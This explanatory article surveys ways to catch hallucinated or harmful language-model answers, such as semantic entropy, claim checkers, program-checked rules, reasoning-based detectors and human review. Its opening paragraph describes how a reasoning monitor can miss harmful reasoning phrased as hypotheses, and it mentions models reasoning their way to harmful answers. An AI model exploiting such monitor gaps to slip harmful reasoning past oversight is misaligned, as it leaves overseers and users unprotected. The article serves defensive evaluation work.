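To limit false alarms, the monitor is instructed not to flag guesses and hypotheses such as "Maybe X is true". This is sensible for mathematics, where models try out ideas and drop them. But the models that reasoned their way to harmful answers often used a phrase like "maybe the user is a security professional", which the monitor might not flag under this rule. The monitor also has no more information than the model. If the user never mentioned warfarin, every step towards recommending aspirin may look sound.

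### Comparing several answers

Once there is an answer, a simple check is to ask the same question again. A model that is guessing will often guess differently. Wording gets in the way, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

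semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

In one example, a model was asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. Suppose five samples contain three answers of G12C and two of G12D. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all five agreed and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five differed. A developer picks a cutoff, and when the entropy is above it, the software withholds the answer, warns the user or runs a search.

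The researchers measured how often a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one, where 50% is no better than chance. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached 79%, against 69% for a version that ignored meaning. In one case the grouping wrongly treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which led the method to flag a correct reply.

The method cannot detect an error that a model repeats in every sample, and newer models seem to make more such errors on some tasks. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested the method on GPT-5.4 with seven datasets. It scored between 48% and 62%, and was within two points of chance on four of the datasets. Across the models they studied, when a model hallucinated on a question, the share of cases in which every sampled answer had the same meaning ranged from 39% on one dataset to 99% on another.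 They grouped answers by a similarity score, which can treat two answers that differ by one digit as the same, and this may account for some of the failures.

For GPT-5.4, a score based on how much token probabilities varied between samples did better on all seven datasets, ranging from 56% to 81%. The score still misses errors that the model makes with consistent confidence, and not every company's API provides token probabilities. The jury question causes the opposite problem, because the samples may disagree even though each answer is correct somewhere.

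Invented details also tend to come in runs, and the later ones are harder to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), Chakrabarti found that fabrications directly following another had about 30% lower semantic entropy than the first in a run and were nearly four times as common. For example, a model that has invented a prize may then invent its year and sponsor with little sign of uncertainty. The comparison covered only small models, with up to 8 billion weights.

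### Checking claims against sources

Claim checkers compare an answer with evidence instead of with other answers. The survey of trustworthiness by Wang and colleagues describes a four-stage version: split the answer into claims, find the relevant source passage for each, judge whether the passage supports the claim, and combine the verdicts. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that such checks depend on how well the software splits the answer into claims and finds the evidence. If the software shortens "aspirin is safe with warfarin if your doctor has agreed" to "aspirin is safe with warfarin", it checks a different claim.

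The checker in *HalluHard* reads full documents, and its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time. An older method that reads only search snippets matched them 81.8% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of claims, so the better checker agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison used only about 120 claims from ten answers.

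Checkers that need less computation measure how similar an answer is to its source, but this method can fail badly. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a false alarm rate of 0% on artificial hallucinations, which researchers made by swapping answers between questions, and 100% on hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote. A summary that changes a dose from 3 mg to 5 mg is almost identical to the source letter, while a correct paraphrase may share few words with it.

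Claims that go beyond their source are also easy to miss. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) sorts the errors that detectors missed into categories, including claims that are broader or more certain than the source and claims credited to the wrong source or person. Another category covers passages that human annotators had wrongly or doubtfully marked as errors, so some of a detector's apparent misses can come from the test's labels.

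Even a perfect check of individual claims would pass the film answer's reasoning, since every step is true. Chu and colleagues identified 145 responses in which each step had support but the response as a whole failed. With the threshold set to pass at least 95% of reliable responses, the best of three claim checkers caught 11% of these 145 failed responses.

### Rules that a program can check

Some requirements are precise enough for an ordinary program to enforce. In the example of the child's medicine, the rule is

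dose = 15 mg × weight in kg

If the model states a weight of 20 kg and a dose of 660 mg, the program computes 300 mg and rejects the answer. A similar program could confirm that a refund offer matches the company's written policy, or that a function used in code exists. The code check would be useful because, in *HalluHard*, 32.2% of GPT-5.2's programming answers used or tried to install something that doesn't exist, and 15.8% still did so with web search.

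Such a check applies its rules without mistakes and gives the same result every time. But it relies on the facts the model supplies. If the model has changed 44 pounds to 44 kg, a dose of 660 mg satisfies the formula and passes. The program should therefore take the weight and its unit directly from what the parent typed. It also can't check requirements that nobody can write down exactly, such as when a headache is worrying enough to mention a hospital.

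### When errors are rare

Many of these checks use a language model as a detector. Letting the model reason before it gives a verdict can improve its overall accuracy but make it catch fewer bad answers when false alarms must be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), at Apple and the University of Maryland, tested detectors of hallucinations and unsafe content with and without a chain of thought. For Lynx-8B, a detector trained to compare answers with sources, reasoning raised accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0%. But when the researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged no more than 1% of good answers, it caught 35.4% of hallucinations with reasoning and 46.5% without.

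Reasoning pushed the detectors towards extreme confidence, even when they were wrong. One detector initially gave a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI a 9% chance of being unsafe, but raised it to 99% by the end of its chain of thought. Raising the threshold doesn't remove such mistakes, because their scores are as high as those of correct verdicts.

A 1% limit matters when most answers are right. In the study, Lynx-8B with reasoning, at its usual threshold, caught 82.9% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 17.3% of good answers. At those rates, if 100 of an assistant's 10,000 answers contained a hallucination, Lynx-8B would catch about 83 of them and wrongly flag about 1,713 good answers.

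| Lynx-8B setting | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, usual threshold | 83 | 1,713 | 5% |
| Reasoning, 1% false alarms | 35 | 99 | 26% |
| No reasoning, 1% false alarms | 47 | 99 | 32% |

At the usual threshold, 19 out of 20 warnings would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them. If 2,000 of the 10,000 answers contained hallucinations, about 55% of warnings at the same threshold would be correct. A detector that works well on a benchmark with many errors can therefore be nearly useless in a product that makes few errors.

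Reasoning sometimes helped. On questions about Covid, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at the same 1% limit. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked best overall, catching 58.0% of hallucinations across all the hallucination datasets, compared with 39.2% for reasoning alone and 51.8% without reasoning. Averaging was also as accurate as reasoning alone, but it requires running the detector twice.

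### Judging the whole answer or plan

A check for harmful combinations has to include all the facts at once. For the newsletter, it should cover the full draft, who will read it and what the employees have agreed to share. In a conversation, the last exchange may look harmless by itself. For example, a user might mention warfarin, talk about other things and later ask how many aspirin to take for a headache. "Two tablets" is an ordinary dose, so a check can catch the danger of combining the two drugs only if it includes the earlier message.

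Evidence that such checks work comes mostly from related problems. Chu and colleagues studied errors in question answering rather than harms. They had one model judge whether the reasoning addressed the question and another judge whether it led to the stated answer. Each caught about 42% of the responses that had sound steps but failed overall, roughly four times as many as the best claim checker. The first was better at spotting reasoning about the wrong question, and the second at spotting answers that didn't follow from the reasoning, like "*Please Give*", so it makes sense to use both.

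For agents, the equivalent is to review the whole plan before the first action. Ahad and colleagues tested this on only 14 office scenarios and eight harmless controls. The perfect detection rate they report means little because they counted a plan as harmful only if the check had flagged it. The check flagged none of the eight controls, but one that wrongly stopped 30% of harmless plans would still pass all eight about 6% of the time, so a company could not assume that the check would let ordinary work through.

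### When human review helps

People can catch errors that software misses, but careful checking is slow. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to extract and check the roughly 120 claims in the *HalluHard* comparison, or about an hour per answer. At that pace, a reviewer would need about 1,800 hours to check everything Lynx-8B flagged at its usual threshold in the example above, and about 146 hours at the strict threshold without reasoning.

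Careful reviewers also disagree. In the study by Chu and colleagues, two people assessed each response, and a third had to settle a disagreement or an inconsistency in 31.7% of cases. The pairs agreed on at least 95% of individual yes-or-no judgements, but each response required several. Reviewers also tend to overlook omissions, so it may help if they list what a safe answer must mention before they read the model's answer.

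If reviewers receive only flagged answers, 53 of the 100 hallucinations would reach users unreviewed at the strict threshold without reasoning. Spot checks would find few of them, since a random sample of 200 unflagged answers would contain about one hallucination.

Companies can get more from reviewers by having them check the answers where a mistake would do the most harm, whether or not the detector flags them. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief before filing it, which is quicker than checking a research summary line by line. A pharmacist can review all advice that involves blood thinners, but needs the user's full list of medicines as well as the model's answer, because "take two aspirin" doesn't show that the user takes warfarin.
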